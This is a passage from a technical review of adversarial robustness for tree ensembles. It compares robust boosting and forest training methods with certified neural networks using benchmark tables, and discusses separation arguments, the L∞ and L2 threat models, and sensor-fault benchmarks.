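The first split has a robust score of 0. Suppose a second split, on another feature, puts three legitimate payments and one fraudulent payment on the left, and one legitimate and three fraudulent on the right, with no payment within ε of the threshold. This split scores 0.5 whatever the attacker does. Ordinary XGBoost would choose the first split, and the robust version would choose the second.

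The four arrangements may not include the worst case. Suppose two legitimate payments are safely on each side of the threshold, and four fraudulent ones are just to the right of it. All four arrangements give a score of 0.53. But if the attacker moves only two of the fraudulent payments, each side has two of each kind and the score is 0. The method therefore has no guarantee, and the finished model has to be tested.

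For models that distinguish the digits 2 and 6, robust training raised the exact average L∞ distance from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The gains were smaller on some tabular data. On ijcnn, the average rose from 0.031 to 0.037 and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 95.9%. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset, the average rose from 0.034 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. The distances don't reflect the lost accuracy, because Chen and colleagues attacked only inputs that each model classified correctly.

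### Minimising a proved bound

Chen and colleagues' method scores a new split using gradients computed at the unperturbed training examples. But an attacker who pushes an input across the new threshold may cross thresholds in earlier trees at the same time. Andriushchenko and Hein account for this with their per-tree bound, which adds up the worst leaf value the attacker can reach in each tree.

During training, the algorithm stores this worst-case total for every example and chooses new leaf values to minimise the loss at the updated totals. Suppose an example has a functional margin of 1.2 but a worst-case total of only 0.4. A new stump adds 0.3 on the example's side of the threshold and subtracts 0.3 on the other. The functional margin rises to 1.5 however close the threshold is to the example. The worst-case total rises to 0.7 if the threshold is more than ε away, but falls to 0.1 if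 it is closer. Training therefore favours thresholds that are within ε of few examples.

If several neighbouring thresholds give the same robust loss, the algorithm takes the middle one. In the earlier example, one class never has a value above 0.04 and the other never has one below 0.60. With ε = 0.25, neither class can cross a threshold between 0.29 and 0.35, so the algorithm would choose 0.32.

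After growing each tree, it removes splits that don't help, so every new tree lowers the bound on the robust training loss. Training takes longer than with ordinary boosting. In the worst case, training time grows with the square of the number of examples, while XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared four ways to train boosted trees. One of them adds adversarial examples from their Cube attack to the training data at every boosting round. Each cell gives the error without an attack, followed by the exact robust test error:

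| Dataset | L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Cube examples | Chen and colleagues | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 → 81.0% | 0.0 → 27.0% | 0.7 → 13.1% | 0.7 → 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 → 55.2% | 26.6 → 46.8% | 22.1 → 40.3% | 27.3 → 35.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4 → 37.6% | 10.9 → 24.8% | 10.2 → 24.2% | 6.9 → 21.3% |
| MNIST, 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 0.1 → 90.7% | 1.3 → 9.0% | 0.3 → 2.9% | 0.2 → 1.3% |
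| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.4 → 89.6% | 2.3 → 15.1% | 0.5 → 6.9% | 0.7 → 3.8% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 → 99.8% | 5.5 → 14.1% | 3.1 → 13.2% | 3.6 → 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 → 6.0% | 1.0 → 8.4% | 1.5 → 9.7% | 2.6 → 4.7% |
| Traffic signs, speed limits 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 → 31.4% | 16.2 → 26.7% | 11.5 → 28.8% | 13.8 → 20.9% |

Training on the proved bound gave the lowest robust error on all eight datasets. On the dataset of 2s and 6s, it reduced the error from 89.6% to 3.8%. These errors are exact, so the improvement isn't due to a weak attack.

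On the diabetes dataset, the robust model's 35.7% error under attack is no better than that of a model that always predicts "no diabetes". About 35% of the people in the dataset have diabetes, so always predicting "no diabetes" gives an error of about 35% under any attack. The robust model is more accurate than that when it isn't attacked.

Adding adversarial examples helped less, and it increased the robust error on one of the traffic-sign tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this approach works poorly with boosting because existing trees stay fixed. Each round adds examples that fool the current model, but only later trees can learn from them, so the weaknesses of the earlier trees remain in the final sum. A network can keep adjusting all its weights as new adversarial examples arrive.

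For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein could also train on the exact robust loss, because the worst case is quick to compute. Using the exact loss made little difference. On 2s and 6s, the robust error was 9.2% with the exact loss and 9.1% with the bound. Training with the bound took about a quarter of the time on average.

### Boosted trees against certified networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with convolutional networks that other researchers had trained to be certifiable. They took the network results from papers by Gowal, Xiao, Wong, Croce and Dvijotham, each with co-authors. In this table, the error under attack is a lower limit on the robust test error and the certified error is an upper limit:

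| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Error without attack | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% | 12.46% |
| | Gowal network | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| | Xiao network | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| | Wong network | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.15% | 23.17% | 23.17% |
| | Croce network | 14.50% | 26.60% | 30.70% |
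| | Wong network | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.46% | 74.69% | 74.69% |
| | Gowal network | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| | Dvijotham network | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
| | Wong network | 71.33% | not given | 78.22% |
| | Xiao network | 59.55% | 73.22% | 79.73% |

The two limits are equal for the trees, so their robust errors are exact to the precision shown. That is enough to decide most of the comparisons. On MNIST, Gowal's network is more robust than the trees, because its error can't exceed 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, the Gowal and Dvijotham networks are both more robust than the trees. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees are more robust than either network, because attacks raise both networks' errors above the trees' 23.17%.

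On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xiao's networks have higher certified errors than the trees but lower errors under attack, so either model could be more robust.

The trees' MNIST result is much better than after ordinary training, when changes averaging just 0.014 are enough to fool a boosted model.

Andriushchenko and Hein think the results are close because the certified networks of the time were so over-regularised at large L∞ budgets that they performed about as well as simple trees, which decide on individual pixel values. Training a network to have a tight certificate restricts what it can learn, and a looser bounding method requires a stronger restriction. For trees, the per-tree bound is tight enough that training on it restricts the model less.

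This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the certified networks misclassify at least half of the photographs even without an attack. It also implies that networks should outperform the trees as methods for bounding and training them improve. Gowal's network already did so on both datasets where it appears.

The comparison leaves out networks trained on adversarial examples without a certificate. Andriushchenko and Hein note that these usually do better under attack than certifiable networks and make far fewer errors on unaltered images. The trees would therefore probably compare less well with the most robust networks than with the most certifiable ones. Andriushchenko and Hein also excluded smoothed networks, because randomised smoothing is competitive only for small L∞ budgets.

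All the networks in the table date from 2019 or earlier. In these results, boosted trees were competitive with the certifiable networks of that time on small images, but the results can't show whether trees still compete with networks trained in 2025 or 2026.

### Faster robust training for trees

Later work on trees has mostly focused on speeding up robust training. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced GROOT, which replaces Chen and colleagues' search for the worst arrangement with a formula. GROOT scores splits by Gini impurity, which is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The attacker tries to maximize the average impurity of the two sides of the split.

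If only malicious examples can move, the best number to place on the left is

$$x' = \frac{L_0 (R_1 + I_1) - L_1 R_0}{L_0 + R_0},$$

where $L_0$ and $R_0$ are the benign examples on each side, $L_1$ and $R_1$ are the malicious examples that can't cross the threshold, and $I_1$ is the number that can. Suppose there are six benign examples on the left and two on the right, one fixed malicious example on each side, and six movable ones, all on the right. The average impurity is 0.30, so the split looks useful. The formula gives (6 × 7 − 1 × 2) / 8 = 5. With five of the movable examples on the left, that side has six of each class and the right has two of each. The impurity is then 0.5 and the split is worthless.

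The formula takes the same short time to compute no matter how many examples can move. GROOT trained trees about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that searches through possible attacks, and its trees were about equally robust on average. GROOT also accepts a separate limit for each feature, including features that can't change or can only increase, which suits tabular data better than a single limit for all features.

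Vos and Verwer tested single trees up to four splits deep on 14 tabular datasets, under an L∞ budget of 0.1. On the spam dataset, accuracy under attack rose from 34.0% with ordinary training to 87.4% with GROOT. Ordinary and robust trees had the same accuracy under attack on blood-transfusion (76.9%) and haberman (72.2%). Vos and Verwer suggest that the useful features in these two datasets have widely separated values. A simpler explanation is that the trees may mostly predict the more common class, which makes up about 76% of blood-transfusion and 74% of haberman.

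GROOT chooses each split using only the examples that reach that node. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) argues that this can make a tree less robust as it grows. An attacker can sometimes push one training example into several leaves, and the attack succeeds if any of them gives the wrong class. The paper's method, FPRDT, counts those leaves for every example. It then chooses each split to minimise the number of examples that an attacker can make the whole tree misclassify, and splits only if that number would fall.

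Their boosted version, PRAdaBoost, gives more weight to examples that earlier trees get wrong in the worst case. In tests on 18 two-class datasets, Guo and colleagues rated it significantly more robust than Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting on nine, significantly less robust on two and about equal on seven. Three of those nine datasets were pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where PRAdaBoost reached 67% to 70% accuracy under attack and the older method hadn't finished after 12 hours. PRAdaBoost was around ten times faster.

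On 2s and 6s, accuracy under attack was 94.4% for PRAdaBoost and 93.7% for the older method. These figures aren't comparable with the 3.8% error above. Guo and colleagues scaled features from −1 to 1, so their budget of 0.4 is a fifth of the pixel range, whereas a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is nearly a third. Their attack was weaker but the errors were higher, so the models or training settings must also have differed.

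The training-efficiency study by Gerlach and colleagues compared several of these methods on tabular data in 2025. They tuned every model for both accuracy and robustness, and let the ε used in training differ from the one used in testing. Each cell gives the median accuracy without an attack, followed by the accuracy under attack:

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Ordinary boosting | Chen and colleagues' boosting | Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest |
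|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 93 → 84% | 95 → 87% | 94 → 83% | 97 → 86% | 97 → 86% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 85 → 80% | 91 → 80% | 92 → 90% | 92 → 83% | 94 → 92% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 69 → 66% | 73 → 70% | 73 → 72% | 73 → 70% | 70 → 69% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 81 → 81% | 85 → 85% | 85 → 85% | 85 → 84% | 85 → 84% |
| Malware | 0.007 | 56 → 45% | 59 → 46% | 60 → 60% | 58 → 41% | 59 → 58% |
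| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 76 → 3% | 74 → 41% | 78 → 78% | 77 → 10% | 77 → 76% |

Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting and the GROOT forests were the most robust overall. They differed mainly in training time. A GROOT forest took at most 3.2 seconds to train, while the robust boosting took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes.

Robust training made the biggest difference on the fraud data, where attacks within a tiny budget flipped almost every correct prediction of the ordinary boosted model. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen each budget to flip about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but on the fraud data it flipped 87% for the forest in the table. This suggests that a model's settings can greatly affect its robustness even without robust training.

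When the two figures in a cell are equal, the model may be robust, or it may mostly predict the more common class, since an attacker can't change a constant answer. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models for the fraud data mostly predicted the more common class. Reporting errors for each class separately would help tell the two explanations apart.

None of these three studies includes neural networks. Rajhans and Khawarev trained both XGBoost and a small neural network on attack examples from the same security datasets, but they used Square Attack examples with a budget of 0.3 for XGBoost and fast gradient sign examples with a budget of 0.05 for the network. A difference between the retrained models could therefore come from the training examples rather than the type of model.

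### What L∞ robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

For boosted trees, the effect of robust training on accuracy for unaltered inputs varies widely between datasets. With Andriushchenko and Hein's training, the error on these inputs rose by 0.3 percentage points for 2s and 6s, 3.5 points for cod-rna and 4.6 points for diabetes. It didn't change for breast cancer and fell slightly for one of the traffic-sign tasks. They found that accuracy generally falls as the size of the perturbations allowed in training grows.

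Dataset structure can explain some of this variation. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a threshold near 0.5 keeps most of the information, and an attacker has to change a pixel a lot to move it across. If two classes differ only by small amounts on the useful features, an attacker can push inputs across any threshold that separates them. Robust training then has to give up those features, even though they help classify ordinary inputs.

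Robust training can also improve accuracy. In four of Chen and colleagues' 11 comparisons of boosted models, the robust model was at least as accurate as the ordinary one. They suggest that avoiding thresholds near many training examples also protects against random noise in the data. However, they made some of the robust models deeper to keep their accuracy comparable.

In Gerlach and colleagues' study, Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting was more accurate than ordinary boosting on all six datasets, by one to seven points. But the ordinary models may have been tuned to settings that gave up some accuracy for robustness, and a model tuned only for accuracy might have done better. The result therefore doesn't show that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy.

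On MNIST, the ordinary models that Cheng and colleagues attacked had errors of 1.9% for boosted trees and 0.5% for a network. The robust trees have an error of 2.68%, and Gowal's robust network has an error of 1.66%. The increase is about 0.8 percentage points for trees and 1.2 points for networks, but this comparison is rough. The models differ and come from different studies, so the gap between the two increases means little. The robust network is still both more accurate and more robust than the robust trees.

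Certified networks lose much more accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary convolutional networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, while Gowal's certified network classifies only 49.5% correctly. The robust trees classify 41.5% correctly. Their loss of accuracy is harder to judge, because boosted trees that work on raw pixels are poorly suited to photographs to begin with.

On Fashion-MNIST, Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees have an error of 14.15%. Chen and colleagues' ordinary and robust boosted trees both have an error of 9.7%, so their robust training method does not seem to reduce accuracy on this dataset. But they measured robustness on it only with a best-effort attack, which found adversarial examples at an average L∞ distance of 0.156, so it is unclear how much of the difference in accuracy between the two papers' robust trees reflects a difference in robustness.

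### Training for L2

Training for L∞ robustness doesn't reliably protect trees against L2 changes, so Wang and colleagues extended Andriushchenko and Hein's approach to other distances.

The main difficulty is that all features share one L2 budget. If the total budget is 0.5 and an attacker has to cross a threshold 0.3 away to reach a node, only √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4 remains for other features. The remaining budget at each node can differ between training examples, so the algorithm tracks it along each path down the tree. For stumps, it uses the dynamic programming method from verification to estimate the worst case across all features. In both cases, training starts with a small budget and gradually increases it, because starting with the full budget would give the first stumps too much influence over how the attacker can use it.

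Wang and colleagues trained small ensembles for L∞ and for L2, then computed certified errors under L2. The tree ensembles had only three to five trees. Each cell gives the error without an attack, followed by the certified error:

| Dataset | L2 budget | Stumps, L∞ training | Stumps, L2 training | Trees, L∞ training | Trees, L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 for stumps, 0.8 for trees | 4.4 → 99.3% | 8.8 → 39.4% | 1.5 → 97.8% | 12.5 → 55.9% |
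| Sandals and sneakers | 0.4 | 9.3 → 81.1% | 14.6 → 49.6% | 7.7 → 93.5% | 17.4 → 68.2% |
| MNIST, 1s and 5s | 0.8 | 1.3 → 66.5% | 4.4 → 36.6% | 2.1 → 97.7% | 23.3 → 50.5% |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.8 | 3.9 → 85.5% | 13.7 → 77.0% | 3.1 → 100% | 19.8 → 93.6% |

L2 training lowered the certified error in every case, often by a lot, but it raised the error on unaltered inputs by 3 to 21 percentage points compared with L∞ training.

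Most of the remaining certified errors are still very high. The two classes in each image task are roughly equal in size, so a model that gives every image the same label has an error of 44% to 50%, and no attack can increase it. Only the stumps for 1s and 5s do clearly better than that. The stumps for sandals and sneakers do about as well, and the other image models do worse. Their true robust errors may be lower.

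Wang and colleagues also give L2 results for ordinary stumps, but the three results for image datasets look unreliable. They match, to two decimal places, the paper's L∞ results for smaller ensembles at other perturbation budgets, which suggests a copying error. The comparison between L∞ and L2 training doesn't depend on these three results.

The method worked better for L1, the sum of the absolute feature changes. On 2s and 6s with an L1 budget of 1, a 40-stump ensemble had a certified error of 33.5% after L1 training and 44.2% after L∞ training. Without an attack, the errors were 7.7% and 3.9%, respectively.

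Randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, is another way to get L2 robustness. A smoothed network has to estimate the vote from a sample of copies, but one can calculate it exactly for a smoothed stump ensemble because the noise on each feature is independent.

In the ten-stump example, every feature is at 0.03 and every threshold is at 0.05. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02, each feature has an 84% chance of staying below its threshold. The original class wins if at least six of the ten features do, which has a 98.7% chance of happening. The formula for the certified L2 distance then gives 0.02 × 2.24, or about 0.045. The smallest L2 change that fools the original model is 0.049, so here the smoothed model's certificate comes close to the original model's robustness. The certificate also holds with certainty, unlike one based on a sample.

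Real stumps have different leaf values, and several may test the same feature. The calculation must then go through the features one by one and track the probability of every possible total score. Rounding the leaf values keeps the number of totals manageable. Deeper trees are harder because two trees that test the same feature respond to the same noise, so their outputs aren't independent.

The experiments here don't provide a fair L2 comparison, which would require the certified errors of robust trees and robust networks on the same test images at the same budget. Wang and colleagues tested no networks, and Andriushchenko and Hein compared trees with networks only under L∞. The poor L2 results for trees fit the prediction that trees compare worse with networks under L2, but the evidence is weak because the ensembles were tiny and each training set for the image trees had only 1,000 images.

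## Does the difference come from the model family or from data and training choices?

Robust training can make boosted trees that classify the digits 2 and 6 about five times as hard to fool under L∞, and the finished model is still a sum of trees. The model family therefore doesn't determine a model's robustness. It might still make robustness easier or harder to achieve, and there are arguments for both.

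### What the arguments assume

Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that trees are easy to fool, though they note that people might believe trees are more robust than networks because trees lack gradients. The table lists this premise and five others that people could use to argue for either family.

| Premise | Favours | Concerns | Effect on the minimal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees have no useful gradient | Trees | The attacker's method | None |
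| Trees use few features | Trees | The model | None by itself under L∞, often shorter under L2 |
| Coarse splits ignore small changes | Trees | The model | Longer if the thresholds are far from the data |
| A tree's score jumps | Networks | The model | None by itself |
| Trees have no finite Lipschitz constant | Networks | The defender's method of proof | None, but one kind of certificate is unavailable |
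| Thresholds are close to the data | Networks | The model | Shorter if crossing them changes the class |

The premises about coarse splits and close thresholds are competing claims about where training puts the thresholds. Neither is true of every tree ensemble.

Using few features makes a model more robust only if the attacker can't change them. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) tuned its tree models to rely on many features, in the expectation that this would make them more robust.

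Rajhans and Khawarev attribute XGBoost's weakness under Square Attack to its step-shaped score. But a random forest, which also has a step-shaped score, did much better on their phishing data, and so did XGBoost after retraining.

### More trees, deeper trees

A cleaner test is to change one setting and keep the rest the same. Chen and colleagues did this for the number of trees by testing the first trees of a single boosting run, then progressively more of them. These are the average L∞ distances for ordinary boosted models:

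| Dataset | Number of trees | Average L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 20 → 200 | 0.033 → 0.072 |
| Webspam | 10 → 100 | 0.010 → 0.024 |
| Sensorless (motor faults) | 3 → 30 | 0.022 → 0.023 |
| cod-rna | 20 → 200 | 0.057 → 0.052 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 20 → 200 | 0.066 → 0.055 |

More trees seem to improve robustness on two datasets and reduce it slightly on two others. But the distances come from a best-effort attack, which may overestimate them more as the ensemble grows. On five models where Chen and colleagues also ran the exact attack, the best-effort distance was 7% too large with 4 trees, 28% with 20, 52% with 60, 56% with 80, and 2.6 times too large with 1,000. These models also used different datasets, so the number of trees may not be the only cause of the growing error.

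The increase on MNIST could therefore be partly or wholly due to the attack. The exact average for an ordinary boosted model trained on the same digits is 0.014, which is lower than even the 20-tree figure. Rising accuracy might explain the decrease on Covertype, which a worsening attack can't. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.0%, and the attack covers only correctly classified inputs. The newly correct inputs are probably close to the decision boundary, which would lower the average.

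Gerlach and colleagues trained random forests rather than boosted trees, and used an exact solver to search for the L∞ budget that flips 10% of the correct predictions. The forests had 5 to 125 trees, each 3 to 9 splits deep. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect on the budget. The budget was smaller for deeper trees on the Adult, German credit and card-fraud data, but there was no clear pattern on Ionosphere, which has only 351 examples. This budget depends on the most fragile tenth of the inputs, so the average distance could behave differently.

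*Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (2023) seems to contradict the result on depth. Its author generated "adversarial recipes" for getting network attacks past a tree ensemble. For one type of attack, the number of recipes fell from 37 to 0 as the maximum depth rose from 8 to 20, while adding trees made almost no difference. But the number of recipes doesn't measure distance, since evading a model with one recipe may take a smaller change than evading a model with 37. A search that finds no recipes also doesn't prove that none exist.

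On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary boosted trees were much less robust than robustly trained ones at every depth they tried, so making the trees shallower doesn't solve the problem either.

The training procedure matters even when the number and depth of the trees are the same. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest and a boosted model to tell the digits 2 and 6 apart, each with 1,000 trees up to four splits deep. The exact average L∞ distance was 0.121 for the forest and 0.064 for the boosted model. The forest was less accurate, at 98.3% compared with 99.8% for the boosted model.

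### Learning rate, leaf values and binning

In boosting, the learning rate scales the contribution of each new tree. Multiplying all the leaf values of a finished two-class model by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions if the cutoff is zero. The learning rate can therefore affect robustness only by changing which trees boosting adds later and how much the trees contribute relative to each other.

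In *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) studied XGBoost models of Californian house prices. With a learning rate of 1, the error on new data first fell and then rose as the models became more complex. With a rate of 0.1, the error of the complex models didn't rise again on the original data, but it did when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each feature's own. Their remedy keeps the trees' splits but refits the leaf values with a penalty on large ones. This makes the jumps in the model's predictions smaller, which helps against random noise. It may not move the nearest adversarial example further away, because the thresholds stay where they are unless the penalty removes some leaves entirely.

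For neural networks, the apparent effect of the learning rate depends on the attack, so testing only one type of attack can lead to the wrong conclusion about another. In one experiment in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0% under transfer attacks but increased it from 13% to 26% under attacks that query the model directly.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the learning rate or the minimum leaf size on the minimal adversarial distance of boosted trees. But in Gerlach and colleagues' study, tuning several ordinary settings together made some ordinary tree ensembles competitive with robustly trained ones on the Wine, German credit and Adult data.

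Binning replaces a number with 0–1 columns such as "age is 75 or more". Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, tested single decision trees on two versions of a bank's marketing data. The average L∞ distance was 0.50 when all the columns were binary and 0.12 when ten of them were numeric. Accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%.

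A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 explains the 0.50, but much of this gain may come from the change of units. When a customer turns 75, the binary column changes by 1, although their age has hardly changed. An attacker who can alter the original number can still cross the bin's edge with a tiny change.

### The separation argument

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) ask whether the data allow a robust classifier at all. They call data r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. For two classes, they define the score

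$$F(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r},$$

where $\text{dist}(x, X^+)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the positive class, and $\text{dist}(x, X^-)$ is the same for the negative class.

For a positive example, the distance to its own class is 0 and the distance to the other class is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the example by δ changes each distance by at most δ, so the score falls by at most δ/r and stays positive whenever δ is less than r. The same reasoning applies to negative examples and to any distance, including L∞ and L2.

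In the earlier example, the two classes have a gap between them from 0.04 to 0.60 on one feature, so r is 0.28, and Yang and colleagues' classifier puts the boundary at 0.32. A threshold of 0.05 is 0.01 from the nearest data point. A robust model is possible on these data, so the fragility comes from how training set the threshold.

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes, leaving out a few duplicates and badly labelled or noisy images.

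| Dataset | Smallest distance | r | L∞ budget in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

In each case r is larger than the budget. For MNIST, it is even larger than the budget of 0.3 that many researchers use.

### Existing is easier than learning

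The classifier in the proof requires every point that each class can produce, whereas a learning algorithm has only a sample. When Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images, the networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without the test images, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 44% on the test images. These figures come from a best-effort attack, so the true accuracies may be lower. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

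Boosted trees can also fall short of the robustness that the data allow. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that the smallest L∞ distance between people with different labels in the diabetes data is 0.11, so r, which is half that distance, is about 0.055. This means a classifier exists that labels all 768 people correctly, even when each feature changes by up to 0.05. Yet Andriushchenko and Hein's robust boosting had a test error of 35.7% under changes of that size, no better than always predicting "no diabetes".

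Many tabular datasets aren't separated enough for the argument to be useful. Of the 13 that Moshkovitz and colleagues measured, five contained examples with almost identical features but different labels. Separating the classes required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples in those datasets. In a dataset of spam and ordinary email, the smallest distance between the classes was 0.000063, so the proof guarantees nothing at a budget of 0.1. A fairly robust model may still exist, because the smallest distance depends on a single pair of examples.

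A network's design also affects how robust it is after ordinary training. Yang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on MNIST in the ordinary way and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The smaller network kept 59.8% accuracy and the larger one 86.0%. An ordinary boosted model has an average distance of 0.014, so at most 14% of the images it classifies correctly can have a distance of 0.1 or more. The difference between the two families is therefore larger than that between these two networks. But the attack on the networks took only ten gradient steps, so it may have missed adversarial examples, and the trees' average covers only 50 images.

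### Can trees use the available separation?

The value of r depends on the distance measure. Suppose two classes differ by 0.1 on each of 100 features. The L∞ distance between them is 0.1, so r is 0.05. The L2 distance is 1, so r is 0.5.

| Model | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| One stump, threshold halfway | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 stumps with equal votes, one per feature | 0.05 | 0.36 |
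| Linear model with equal weights | 0.05 | 0.5 |

All three models are as robust as the data allow under L∞, but under L2 only the linear model is. The shape of the model can therefore matter more under L2, even when training puts every threshold in the best place. If the classes differed on just one feature, though, r would be 0.05 under both distances, and one stump would be as robust as the data allow.

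Separation also doesn't guarantee that a small tree model can classify the data. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. In any sum of stumps, each feature contributes separately, so the scores of the first pair add up to the same total as those of the second pair. To classify all four points correctly, one total would have to be positive and the other negative, so no sum of stumps can do it. A single tree with two levels of splits can, with every threshold at 0.5.

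Moshkovitz and colleagues prove a general version for single trees. If the data are r-separated and the features range from −1 to 1, some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies all the training examples correctly, where d is the number of features. The tree divides the space into boxes about r wide, so it is also robust around those examples. But its size can grow exponentially with d, and for some datasets any tree that is more accurate than random guessing must be that large.

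Even when a simple robust model exists, an algorithm may never find it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give an example with a histogram classifier, which repeatedly halves a feature's range and predicts the majority class of the training examples in each cell. One class lies between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, and the algorithm assigns it to the upper class by default. A change of 0.1 can therefore flip the prediction for any example between 0.15 and 0.25, however large the training set is. A boundary at 0.375 would prevent this. Nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the best possible robustness on separated data as the training set grows. Real tree algorithms choose their thresholds from the data, so they don't necessarily share the histogram's flaw.

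Moshkovitz and colleagues also designed a boosting method that makes robustness easy to learn. It flips the direction of some features if necessary, then uses only stumps of the form "this feature is at least θ", all with the same positive weight. Raising a feature therefore never lowers the score. Within an L∞ distance of ε, the worst change to a positive example lowers every feature by ε, so training on that one shifted point protects against all other changes within ε. The method's guarantee holds only if a linear model can separate the classes with a margin.

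On heart-disease data, this method raised the average L∞ distance from 0.23 for an ordinary decision tree to 0.32, and accuracy from 76% to 82%. On the spam emails, it raised the distance from less than 0.005 to 0.05 but lowered accuracy from 92% to 79%. The same change in training can therefore lower accuracy a lot on one dataset and not at all on another.

### Why surviving sensor faults is different

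XGBoost handled sensor faults well in a recent benchmark, which might seem to support the claim that trees are naturally robust. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate a quantity from sensor readings, such as heart rate from a wristband. They simulated ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and a sensor stuck at one value, across nine datasets. Of the nine models tested, XGBoost had the best average rank for error under these faults. Its error was typically 28% higher than on clean data, while the increase for the four networks without special training ranged from 40% to 111%.

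One likely reason is that a tree's output stops changing once a reading passes the last threshold, so an extreme reading can do only limited damage. A network's output may keep changing. The tree's limit helps against large faults but not against tiny changes near a threshold.

Brandt and colleagues chose the faults in advance, applied them to one sensor at a time and averaged the results. But an attacker looks for the most damaging change and can combine several features. In the ten-stump example, changing one feature by any amount can only lower the score from 1.0 to 0.8, so no single fault can flip the prediction. Small changes to six features can.

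A linear model with the same score and a slope of −1 for each feature is less resistant than the stumps to a fault in a single feature, but it is five times as robust under L∞ and more than six times as robust under L2. Raising one feature by more than 1 flips its prediction, while an L∞ attacker has to raise all ten by more than 0.1.

The benchmark also has a worst-case measure, which is the lowest severity at which any fault in any sensor makes a model no better than always predicting the average. XGBoost ranked only sixth of nine on it, although the differences between models weren't statistically significant. Even this measure isn't a minimal adversarial distance, because a low-severity fault can change the input a lot. For example, a sensor stuck near its average value counts as a low-severity fault, but the reading it replaces may have been far from average.
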